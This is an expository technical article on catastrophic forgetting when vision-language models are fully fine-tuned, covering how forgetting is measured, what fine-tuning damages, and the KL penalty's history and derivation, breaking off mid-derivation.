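# Catastrophic forgetting in fully fine-tuned vision-language models, and the KL penalty as a remedy

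## Vision-language models, fine-tuning and how forgetting is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model, or MLLM. Developers often adapt an existing VLM to a narrow domain, such as pathology slides or bird species, because training a new one can cost millions of dollars. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to reproduce given answers token by token. The model gets better at the new task but often gets worse at things the base model (the model before this fine-tuning) could already do. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting when it is large. One proposed remedy, the KL penalty, adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the base model.

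### From an image and a question to the next token

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the size the language model uses. A language decoder, an ordinary text-generating transformer, takes the converted vectors and the question as input and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an early, very simple version called LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix. Newer models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, have more elaborate parts but keep the same layout (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

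By the figures in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model turns a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels into 256 visual tokens. The encoder cuts the photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, 32 across and 32 down, and produces a vector of 1,280 numbers for each of the 1,024 squares. The projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring squares and maps each group to one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same size as the decoder's word vectors. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens, which enter the decoder's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.

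The decoder passes the whole sequence through 28 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector for each position. The decoder converts the vector at the last position into 151,646 scores, one for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer ends.

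### What fine-tuning changes

SFT adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the given answer become more probable. For one training example the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the trainable weights and yₜ for the t-th token of the answer. This is the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers its average over the data. The sum covers only the answer tokens; Liu and colleagues compute no loss on the question. At every position the model conditions on the correct earlier tokens and not on tokens it would have produced itself. A correct token with probability 0.1 costs 2.30 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.9 costs 0.11.

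The loss is computed only on the training data, so it can fall steadily while the model's answers on other images and questions change in any way.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model or in a named part of it, and papers differ on which part. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses "full" to mean training the encoder, projector and decoder together. *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean training the whole decoder with the encoder and projector frozen, which *Model-Dowser* (2026) describes as typical. The choice makes only a limited difference, because training the decoder accounts for most of the learning and most of the forgetting. Zhu and colleagues taught LLaVA-OneVision five tasks in sequence. Training all three parts raised the score on each new task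 by an average of 29.9 points and lowered the average score on eight unrelated benchmarks by 27.4. Training only the decoder gave a gain of 31.8 and a loss of 23.3, while training only the projector changed both scores by less than 3 points.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the main alternative to full fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to each chosen matrix.

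### The distance between two models' outputs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With p for the base model's probabilities and q for the tuned model's, the two directions are

forward KL: KL(base || tuned) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

reverse KL: KL(tuned || base) = Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a))

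where the sum runs over all possible next tokens a. Forward KL averages the log-ratio under the base model's probabilities, reverse KL under the tuned model's.

In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens is asked what a photograph of some herons shows. The base model favours "herons", but after fine-tuning on a counting task it favours "three".

| Next token | Base | Tuned | Forward term | Reverse term |
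|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herons" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 ln 7 = 1.362 | 0.1 ln(1/7) = −0.195 |
| "birds" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 ln 2 = 0.139 | 0.1 ln(1/2) = −0.069 |
| "three" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 ln(1/8) = −0.208 | 0.8 ln 8 = 1.664 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.29 nats | 1.40 nats |

The two values are close here but can differ more. If fine-tuning lowered the probability of "herons" to 0.001 and added the difference to "three", forward KL would rise to 4.50 nats and reverse KL only to 1.90. Forward KL is more sensitive when the tuned model gives almost no probability to an output that was likely under the base model, while reverse KL increases most when the tuned model makes likely an output that was very unlikely under the base model.

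Papers do not use these names consistently. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(base || tuned), the opposite of the usage above, so checking the order of the arguments is safer than relying on the label.

The divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is built from token-level terms like those in the table. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the chain rule for KL in general form, which adds the divergence for the first token, the divergence for the second given the first, and so on. Tang and Munos write the sequence-level KL(tuned || base) as the expected sum of the token-level divergences, where the tuned model generates the text that precedes each token. For KL(base || tuned), the base model generates that text. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token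 adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, which is one reason some papers report an average per token instead of a sum.

Nobody can enumerate all possible answers, so in practice one samples some text and computes the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is no higher than that of the simpler method, which uses only the sampled tokens. Some training code doesn't sample at all. For example, Zhu and colleagues add a KL term to the SFT loss and compute it along the training answers, which neither model wrote. This term takes little compute and still pulls the two models together, but it is not the sequence-level KL in either direction.

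Any KL figure also depends on the images and prompts used to compute it. A fine-tuned model can stay close to its base model on bird photographs but drift far from it on charts. A KL penalty's anchor inputs are the inputs on which it is computed, which may be the fine-tuning data or other data.

### Benchmarks for what a model has lost

*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of VLMs, compared each VLM's accuracy at classifying images with that of its own vision encoder. The VLMs mostly failed to match their encoders. Researchers now commonly measure forgetting more directly, by scoring the base and tuned models on the same benchmarks outside the fine-tuning domain and reporting the change.

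Three of these benchmarks come up constantly:

- MMMU tests college-level knowledge and reasoning. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, collected about 11,500 questions with images from 30 subjects, 94% of them multiple-choice. Random choice scores 22% on the validation set.
- POPE tests object hallucination, meaning claims about objects that are not in the picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced its yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The absent objects may be random ones, objects common across the dataset, or objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) calls this last set the hardest, because a model can fail it by answering from expectation.
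- MME covers 14 subtasks, again with yes/no answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, put ten of them under perception (counting, colour, position, reading text, recognising landmarks and so on) and four under cognition (such as arithmetic and translation). The maximum is 2,000 points for perception and 800 for cognition, and some papers report only the perception part.

None of these benchmarks measures visual ability alone. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) reports that text-only language models answer some MMMU questions correctly without the image, so a stable MMMU score can partly reflect knowledge the model has retained from text.

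Models can also score points on yes/no and multiple-choice tests by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/k, so s = (ka − 1)/(k − 1). *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) uses this correction for text-only models. On a four-option test, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% means that the known share fell from 73% to 60%. The raw score understates the loss because the model now guesses some of the forgotten answers correctly. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan et al., 2026) applies the formula to Janus-Pro-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA. The model's base accuracy on POPE was 87.7%, but the corrected share, which is what it could actually lose, was about 75.5%.

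An average has another weakness, which is that gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Harmon and colleagues count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and subtract the number expected from chance. Without the subtraction, two coin-flipping "models" would show 25% forgetting on yes/no questions. (For the fall from 80% to 70%, their text puts forgetting at about 6% after correction. Their formula, applied to the 10% they start from, gives 8%.)

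Both corrections assume that a model guesses evenly when it does not know the answer, and narrow fine-tuning can badly break that assumption. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name the objects in photographs, then asked it other questions about similar photographs, with the object's name among the wrong options. The model kept choosing the name, so its accuracy was 5.55%, where even guessing would give about 25%. *SEFE*, a paper on teaching VLMs a series of tasks, makes a related distinction between essential forgetting, where the model has lost the knowledge, and superficial forgetting, where it answers in a format that the scorer cannot use. A benchmark score alone does not distinguish between the two.

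### Why one checkpoint is not enough

A model's score depends considerably on which checkpoint, or saved copy from training, is tested. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on one image dataset, training either the projector alone or the projector plus LoRA on the decoder, accuracy on other datasets first rose and then fell. Answers to individual questions are even less stable. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that text-only models' answers to many questions switch repeatedly between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing the final model with the best earlier checkpoint can exaggerate forgetting, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), also on text-only models, shows that this comparison can produce apparent forgetting even when the true success rate never fell.

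Two problems are more serious than noise. First, a retention score means little without the new-task score. As Colasurdo and colleagues point out, a model that barely changed could not have forgotten anything, so "no forgetting" is informative only if the model learned something substantial. Second, a single run can make a method such as full fine-tuning look far worse than it is. Li and colleagues trained the full decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B twice on the same image-naming task, with learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. The two models scored 91.56% and 91.37% on the new task, but on unrelated questions about unfamiliar images the first lost 33.6 points and the second lost 1.5.

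Some papers combine the two scores into one number. *Model-Dowser* uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on old and new tasks, which is low if either accuracy is low. But a model with 90% on the old tasks and 30% on the new one gets the same 45% as a model with the figures reversed, so the score doesn't distinguish forgetting the old tasks from failing to learn the new one.

The learning-forgetting frontier is the better tool. It shows the best retention of prior abilities that a method reaches at each level of new-task performance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) drew such frontiers for text-only language models and a robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings, plotted each one's new-task score against its score on earlier abilities, and kept the points that no other run beat on both scores. If one method's frontier lies above another's, it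 forgets less for the same gain. The comparison is fair only if each method's settings were tuned properly, because poor tuning also lowers a frontier.

### Four views of what prevents forgetting

Researchers disagree about which part of training to control to preserve prior abilities. One view is that forgetting comes from a shift in the model's output probabilities, so training should keep them close to the base model's, for example with a KL penalty. Another is that training should restrict changes to the weights, as LoRA does. A third attributes forgetting to the training answers. Shenfeld and colleagues, and for VLMs *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), argue that a model forgets less when it learns from answers it was already likely to give. Li and colleagues argue that VLMs need no special method, only a low learning rate and, when the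 training questions are too uniform, some general data mixed in.

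## What full fine-tuning damages, and how

Full fine-tuning damages prior abilities because a model uses the same weights for every input, while the training loss covers only the inputs in the new dataset. An update that makes the model more likely to answer "three" to a counting question about a photograph also changes how it is likely to describe that photograph when asked. The size of this side effect depends on how similarly the model processes the two inputs.

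### How one update spreads to other inputs

Let z(a) be the decoder's score for token a at one position in an answer, and p(a) its probability after softmax. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores gives

∂L/∂z(a) = p(a) − e(a)

where e(a) is 1 for the token in the training answer and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the predicted distribution minus the given answer. Training moves the scores the opposite way, raising the given token and lowering all the others in proportion to their probability. In the earlier heron example, the base model gave "herons" a probability of 0.7, "birds" 0.2 and "three" 0.1. If the training answer is "three", the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), so most of the downward push falls on the answer the model had favoured.

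But training can only change scores by changing weights. The simplest case is the decoder's last matrix W, which turns the hidden vector h at a position into scores, z = Wh. A gradient step with learning rate η changes W by −η(p − e)hᵀ. On a different input, with hidden vector h′, the scores then change by

Δz′ = −η (p − e)(h · h′)

The second input gets the same push as the first, scaled by the dot product of the two hidden vectors, so it is unaffected only if that product is zero. Suppose the second input is a request for a caption, the dot product is 0.5, and the model starts with the same three probabilities. With η = 1, one step on the counting question raises the probability of "three" in the caption from 10% to 19% and lowers that of "herons" from 70% to 59%. Real steps are far smaller, but a narrow dataset produces thousands of them in similar directions.

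*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies text-only models, gives the general formula, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After a step on input x with answer y, the log-probabilities on another input x′ change by approximately

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient above. K measures how much the scores on the two inputs depend on the same weights, across all layers, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it holds for small steps. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* derives a version for VLMs, assuming that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during training.

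Spillover of this kind also happens when developers first train a model, but the captions, charts and conversations in that data produce gradients that counteract it. A narrow dataset has no such examples. Training on it only ever pushes down a token that never appears in the new answers, because the token's gradient p(a) is never negative. Zhai and colleagues showed the extreme case with ResNet-18, an image classifier with no language component. They trained it on half of a dataset's classes and then on the other half, and accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero on all four datasets they tried.

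### Confident conflicts

Some training tokens probably do much more damage than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) singles out "confident conflicts", positions where the model puts nearly all its probability on one token but the training answer contains another. In the paper's example, the model assigns high probability to "ball" but is trained on "truncated icosahedron". At these positions the training token has low probability and the distribution has low entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Confident conflicts form a distinct cluster in answers written by people or other models, but are rare in answers sampled from the model itself, because sampling seldom picks low-probability tokens.

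As a test, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned text-only models on mathematics and removed the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their general benchmarks.

They attribute this to confident conflicts, which produce very large gradients that overwrite general representations. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Suppose the given token has a probability of 0.01. If a single rival has 0.98, the gradient on the scores has a length of 1.39. If 99 rivals share the rest equally, its length is 0.99. Low probability therefore accounts for most of the size, and the model's confidence adds about 40%. Confidence affects the gradient's direction more than its size. In the first case, almost all of the downward push falls on one token, which may well be the right answer to many other questions.

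Masking can also interfere with learning the new task. In a related run, Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and the model's average mathematics score fell to 65.6, from 68.3 for the base model. Because the model got worse at the new task, this run is poor evidence about how to learn without forgetting.

Their final method is more informative because it keeps every token and multiplies each token's loss by its normalised entropy. The table shows average scores in mathematics (the new task) and the change in the average score on three general benchmarks.

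| Text-only model | Maths, base | Maths, SFT | Maths, entropy-weighted | General change, SFT | General change, entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | −6.0 | −3.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the best test because it had the most to learn. Weighting removed about two thirds of its forgetting and lowered its mathematics score by one point. For GLM4-9B, weighting removed only about a third of the forgetting. Conflicts therefore seem to explain a good part of the damage in these runs, but Diao and colleagues go too far in calling them the primary cause in general. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), also on language models, reports that a model can learn from ordinary SFT on outside answers and retain its prior abilities if the training settings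 are chosen for both goals. The harm from conflicting tokens must therefore depend heavily on how the model is trained.

Suppressing conflicts can also be the wrong aim. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method would hinder correcting outdated facts. It would also hinder correcting a VLM that confidently misreads pathology slides, since the labels that contradict the model are the reason for training it.

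### The first tests on VLMs

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues compared each VLM with its own vision encoder, using a method they called EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality). They showed the VLM an image, asked what was in it and listed the permitted labels. They then used GPT-3.5 to check whether the answer matched the correct label. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and *mini*ImageNet (100 classes).

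| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | *mini*ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder of LLaVA and Otter | 77.4% | 95.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.0% | 56.7% | 34.5% | 14.1% |
| Otter | 49.6% | 78.1% | 57.6% | 14.9% |
| Encoder of InstructBLIP | 63.7% | 89.7% | 78.9% | 83.8% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 45.1% | 95.0% | 17.0% | 12.8% |

Some errors were ordinary misclassifications, such as reading a 0 as an 8. In others, the model did not follow the instructions. LENS answered one CIFAR-10 question with a list of eight labels, and InstructBLIP described an aquarium fish as "a picture of a fish in a tank".

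Zhai and colleagues described these gaps as catastrophic forgetting, but the comparison doesn't really show that. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen, so it produces the same features as before. The language model may never have learned to name these classes from those features.

Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, because they compare a model with its earlier self. They lacked the resources to train all of LLaVA, so these examples come from LoRA training. After training on handwritten digits, the model answered a question about a photograph of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." After training on *mini*ImageNet, it called an airplane an aircraft carrier and a frog a rhinoceros beetle. As the gradient account predicts, the model gave answers from the new task to questions that resembled it.

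Zhai and colleagues showed *mini*ImageNet pictures to a LoRA model trained on CIFAR-10, whose labels include "dog", "cat" and "ship". The model called French bulldogs "dog" 95% of the time. It called Arctic foxes "dog" in 74% of cases and "cat" in 18%, and aircraft carriers "ship" in 75%. It could still tell these images apart, and its wrong answers were the most similar labels from CIFAR-10.

### Training more of the decoder

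Later work measured the damage from actual full fine-tuning. *Model-Dowser* trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for five epochs on 10,000 examples from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects. It varied how many decoder layers it trained, counting back from the output. It measured prior abilities by the average score on six benchmarks, including tests of reading text in images and answering questions that need outside knowledge.

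| Trained part of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Prior abilities | New task |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.0 | 16.3 |
| Last 20 of 32 decoder layers | 29.2 | 89.7 |
| All 32 decoder layers | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| All 32 decoder layers and the vision encoder | 10.1 | 91.2 |

Training the first 12 layers as well lowered prior ability by about 20 points and raised the new-task score by a tenth of a point. NVILA-Lite-2B, a smaller VLM, showed the same pattern. Training the last 20 of its 28 decoder layers lowered its average score on prior abilities from 62.3 to 21.7, and training all 28 lowered it to 13.8. It scored 92.3 on the new task in both cases.

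*Model-Dowser* attributes this to the early decoder layers, which other research has linked to multimodal understanding. That may be right, but the experiment always adds early layers to the later ones, so the effect could also come from training more weights. A cleaner test would compare training only 12 early layers with training only 12 late ones.

The damage also depended on the new task. When the task was captioning COCO photographs, training the last 20 layers of LLaVA lowered the average on prior abilities only from 61.0 to 57.3, but training the whole decoder and the encoder lowered it to 7.1. All these figures come from one common recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Using a quarter of that rate avoided much of the loss when the last 20 layers were trained on ImageNet-R, leaving prior abilities at 52.5 instead of 29.2, with almost the same score on the new task.

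### Answers in the wrong form

A benchmark score can fall for three different reasons, so a drop from 61 to 9 does not necessarily mean that the model has lost nearly everything. The model may no longer follow the instructions or the required answer format. Its visual features may have degraded, so that it misses necessary detail in the image. Or it may have lost the knowledge or skill that the question tests.

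Fine-tuning can almost eliminate a model's ability to answer in certain formats while leaving other abilities intact. *Model-Dowser* trained the last 20 layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on IconQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams. The model's score fell from 70.8 to 0.0 on TextVQA, which requires short written answers, and from 62.3 to 0.0 on GQA, which tests reasoning about objects in photographs. But its score on the English version of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, barely changed, from 78.1 to 78.0. Most likely, the model now answered every question as if it were multiple-choice. Part of its rise from 0.1% to 95% on IconQA must also have come from learning the expected answer format, because the base model scored well below what guessing would give.

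*SEFE* tested this more directly by changing the training answers. It first fully fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on eight tasks in sequence, starting with ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At the end, the model scored 2.95% on ScienceQA. In a second run, it rewrote a fifth of each task's examples in other styles (yes/no, multiple choice, short answers and explanations), keeping the total number the same. The final ScienceQA score was 74.5%, and the average drop on a task between learning it and finishing the sequence shrank from 30.4 points to 15.4.

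So about half of the measured forgetting went away with more varied answers. This doesn't prove that the first model had kept all its scientific knowledge, because the second was trained differently. The *SEFE* paper suggests that varied styles make the tasks more alike, which would reduce the changes to the weights and might protect some knowledge too.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar bias in the model's probabilities. They trained LLaVA-OneVision to count objects and then had it write ordinary captions. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any number word or digit. This probability rose as the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks fell, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across training steps and methods. One model trained to count wrote the caption "There are 2 photos in the photo", although its captions still showed that it recognised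 objects and their relations.

Training on counting lowered the model's scores on other benchmarks, but later training on a different narrow task partly restored them, without any practice on the lost abilities. This recovery would be hard to explain if the first round of training had erased the information. Counting may instead have biased the model towards numbers, and the next task may have weakened that bias.

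Li and colleagues reported a model that kept choosing the object's name whatever the question, and this case probably belongs here too. Such wrong answers can be well-formed, so checking the output format won't catch them all.

### Degraded visual features

Freezing the encoder prevents damage to its features, though the decoder may still get worse at using them. Training the encoder can damage the features themselves. A 2026 workshop paper, *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such damage by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL on a spatial reasoning task, separately with SFT and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The researchers then took the vision encoder out of each tuned model and retrained it. The encoder from the SFT run still performed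 worse than the original pre-trained encoder, while the one from the GRPO run performed about as well.

If SFT had only changed the style of the answers, the SFT model's encoder should have recovered. The result is therefore good evidence of lasting damage to visual features, at least under that retraining procedure. It doesn't show that SFT always causes such damage. In the paper's other experiments, on image classification with Qwen2.5-VL, forgetting under SFT depended strongly on the learning rate and the length of training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also cause catastrophic forgetting in VLMs, when they are trained on a series of recent tasks that are less familiar to the base model.

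Zhai and colleagues saw much larger losses when they fine-tuned the encoder of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to text labels. After five epochs on handwritten digits, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 1.0% on *mini*ImageNet, both close to chance. But CLIP needs its image and text vectors to line up, so the training may have broken that alignment and left much of the visual information in place. Retraining the encoder, as the workshop paper did, is a better way to tell whether the model lost visual information or only the alignment.

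In complete VLMs, training only the encoder seems to do less harm than training the decoder. Zhu and colleagues found that training the encoder lowered LLaVA-OneVision's average on unrelated benchmarks by 10.8 points, less than half the loss from training the decoder. But it raised scores on the new tasks by only 9.6 points, less than a third of the decoder's gain, so the two losses were not measured at equal gains.

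Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning*, propose a cause for visual damage. The SFT loss scores only text, so it shapes the visual representations indirectly, through their effect on the next word. Irrelevant visual signals can then build up without being penalised. This is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis about forgetting. The spread of updates through shared weights would be enough on its own to explain damage from tuning the decoder.

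### Lost knowledge

Knowledge loss is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because a model with a bias or impaired vision also gives wrong answers. The large drops reported in *Model-Dowser* don't prove that knowledge was lost. A model that answered every question with the name of an object would fail tests of both factual knowledge and reading, even if it had lost no knowledge.

The best candidate is the forgetting that remained in *SEFE* after the answers became more varied, which averaged 15.4 points per task. Even that figure may include some format loss. One of the eight tasks asked for the coordinates of a box around an object, and the fully fine-tuned model scored zero on it at the end of both runs. None of the added answer styles used box coordinates, so the model may have stopped giving coordinates while still being able to find the object.

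Another *SEFE* experiment, using LoRA, gives stronger evidence for overwriting. With varied answer styles alone, the average drop was 20.3 points. When the researchers also penalised changes to the 2% of entries that had changed most in each earlier task's weight update, the drop shrank to 10.5 points. Both runs used the same answer styles, so format training alone can't explain the difference. Later tasks had probably been overwriting weights that the earlier ones relied on.

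## First view: hold the model's outputs close to the base model's

One view holds that training should constrain a model's outputs and leave its weights free to change as the new task requires. Users see only the answers, so a model that answers every question exactly as it did before fine-tuning has lost nothing, however far its weights have moved. Colasurdo and colleagues say they penalise output changes in their LoRA runs because they want to preserve the output distribution.

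Distance between weights is a poor substitute for distance between outputs. Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward block, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same, so a limit on weight changes would forbid a harmless change. Such a limit might also allow harmful drift, because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs, as Li and Hoiem (2016) point out in *Learning without Forgetting*.

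Li and Hoiem also argue that a network's old-task accuracy cannot change if its old-task outputs stay the same on all relevant images. This is true almost by definition, but the condition is hard to meet for a VLM because nobody can list everything a user might ask. A developer has to compute the penalty on a chosen set of anchor inputs and hope that the protection extends to other inputs.

### Where the penalty came from

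Speech researchers were using a KL penalty by 2013. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) used one to adapt a very large network with a small amount of new speech. The penalty kept the network's probabilities for short units of sound close to those of the unadapted network. They aimed to improve accuracy on the new speech, not to prevent forgetting. Errors fell by 2% to 30% relative to the original system, depending on the test.

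Li and Hoiem used a similar penalty against forgetting, which required no images from the old task. They started from AlexNet, an image classifier trained on either ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) or Places365 (365 kinds of scene), and gave it a second output layer for a new task. Before training, they ran every new image through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old classes. They then trained the whole network to predict the new labels through the new layer and to reproduce the recorded probabilities through the old one.

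Before comparing the two distributions, the penalty took the square root of each probability and rescaled each distribution to sum to one, which gives small probabilities more weight. Other reasonable measures of the mismatch worked about as well. The table shows how many points of old-task accuracy each method lost.

| Old task → new task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Training on both datasets |
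|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC (common objects) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet → CUB (bird species) | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 → CUB | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet → MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty removed more than half of the loss when the new images were photographs, but only about a quarter when they were handwritten digits. Li and Hoiem had expected it to do badly on digits, since the probabilities an ImageNet classifier assigns to a handwritten 7 carry little information about how it classifies photographs. On the bird task, they also tried cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth instead of using the penalty. This gave lower accuracy than the penalty on both the old task (52.2% against 54.7%) and the new one (54.9% against 57.7%).

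Unlike a VLM, the classifier had separate output layers, so raising the probability of "albatross" in the new layer didn't lower the probability of any class in the old one. The labels and the penalty could conflict only through the shared features. A VLM gives all its answers in one vocabulary, so the labels and the penalty act on the same probabilities.

The penalty entered reinforcement learning (RL) at about the same time. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a network that had learned to write melodies from examples and trained it further with rewards for following the rules of music theory. A frozen copy of the original network supplied its probability for each note. The training objective subtracted KL(tuned || base) from the reward so that RL would not overwrite what the network had learned from data.

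Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human judgements. They reduced each answer's reward by β times the log-ratio of its probability under the tuned and base models. They used this term to keep the outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks to keep the text coherent and on topic. These reasons do not include retaining unrelated abilities. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise credits the penalty with preventing distribution collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a few high-reward outputs.

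Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this KL term the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, and most implementations use it. But its success there is limited evidence that it prevents forgetting, because much of its purpose is to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and SFT has no reward model. Video PreTraining (VPT), a 2022 system trained with RL after pre-training, is a closer precedent. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its developers used the KL term specifically to prevent forgetting, and without it training collapsed after some initial progress.

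SFT arguably needs the penalty more than RL does. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, points out that SFT raises the probability of the given answer however unlikely it was under the base model. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) added the penalty when they fine-tuned text-only Qwen2.5 models on questions about electronics. Zhu and colleagues added one when training a VLM.

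### The loss and one training step

At each position t of the given answer, let q be the tuned model's distribution over the next token and p the base model's. Both depend on the image, the question and the earlier tokens of the given answer. The loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ [ −ln q(yₜ) + λ · KLₜ ]

where KLₜ is the divergence between p and q at that position, in either direction. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives plain SFT. One training step goes as follows:

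1. The tuned model processes the image, the question and the given answer in one forward pass, which produces q at every answer position.
2. The frozen base model processes the same input and produces p. This pass stores nothing for computing gradients.
3. At each position, the training code takes −ln q(yₜ) and the KL divergence, summed over the whole vocabulary.
4. The code adds the two parts, with λ as the weight, and computes gradients for the tuned model only. The optimiser then updates that model's weights.

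Chen and colleagues follow this order. Full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the model in memory to run the base model, while a LoRA run can switch off its adapter instead.

Before the first step, the fine-tuned model and the base model are identical, so the KL term and its gradient are both zero. The first update is therefore the same as in plain SFT. The penalty starts to pull the outputs back only after they have moved.

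The sum over the vocabulary is essential. RL code, including Lambert's example, often estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone, as ln q(y) − ln p(y). That shortcut would not work on a given answer, because adding λ(ln q(y) − ln p(y)) to −ln q(y) leaves −(1 − λ) ln q(y) plus a constant, which is the ordinary SFT loss with a smaller weight. The added term would slow training without keeping the probabilities of the other tokens close to the base model's.

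### Forward KL as a softened label

With forward KL, the penalised loss turns out to be ordinary training on different labels. Write e(a) for the label, which is 1 for the given token and 0 for the others. The divergence is

KL(base || tuned) = Σ p(a) ln p(a) − Σ p(a) ln q(a)

The base model is frozen, so the first sum is a constant and has no effect on training. The rest of the loss at one position is

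−Σ e(a) ln q(a) − λ Σ p(a) ln q(a) = −(1 + λ) Σ t(a) ln q(a)

where

t(a) = (e(a) + λ p(a)) / (1 + λ)

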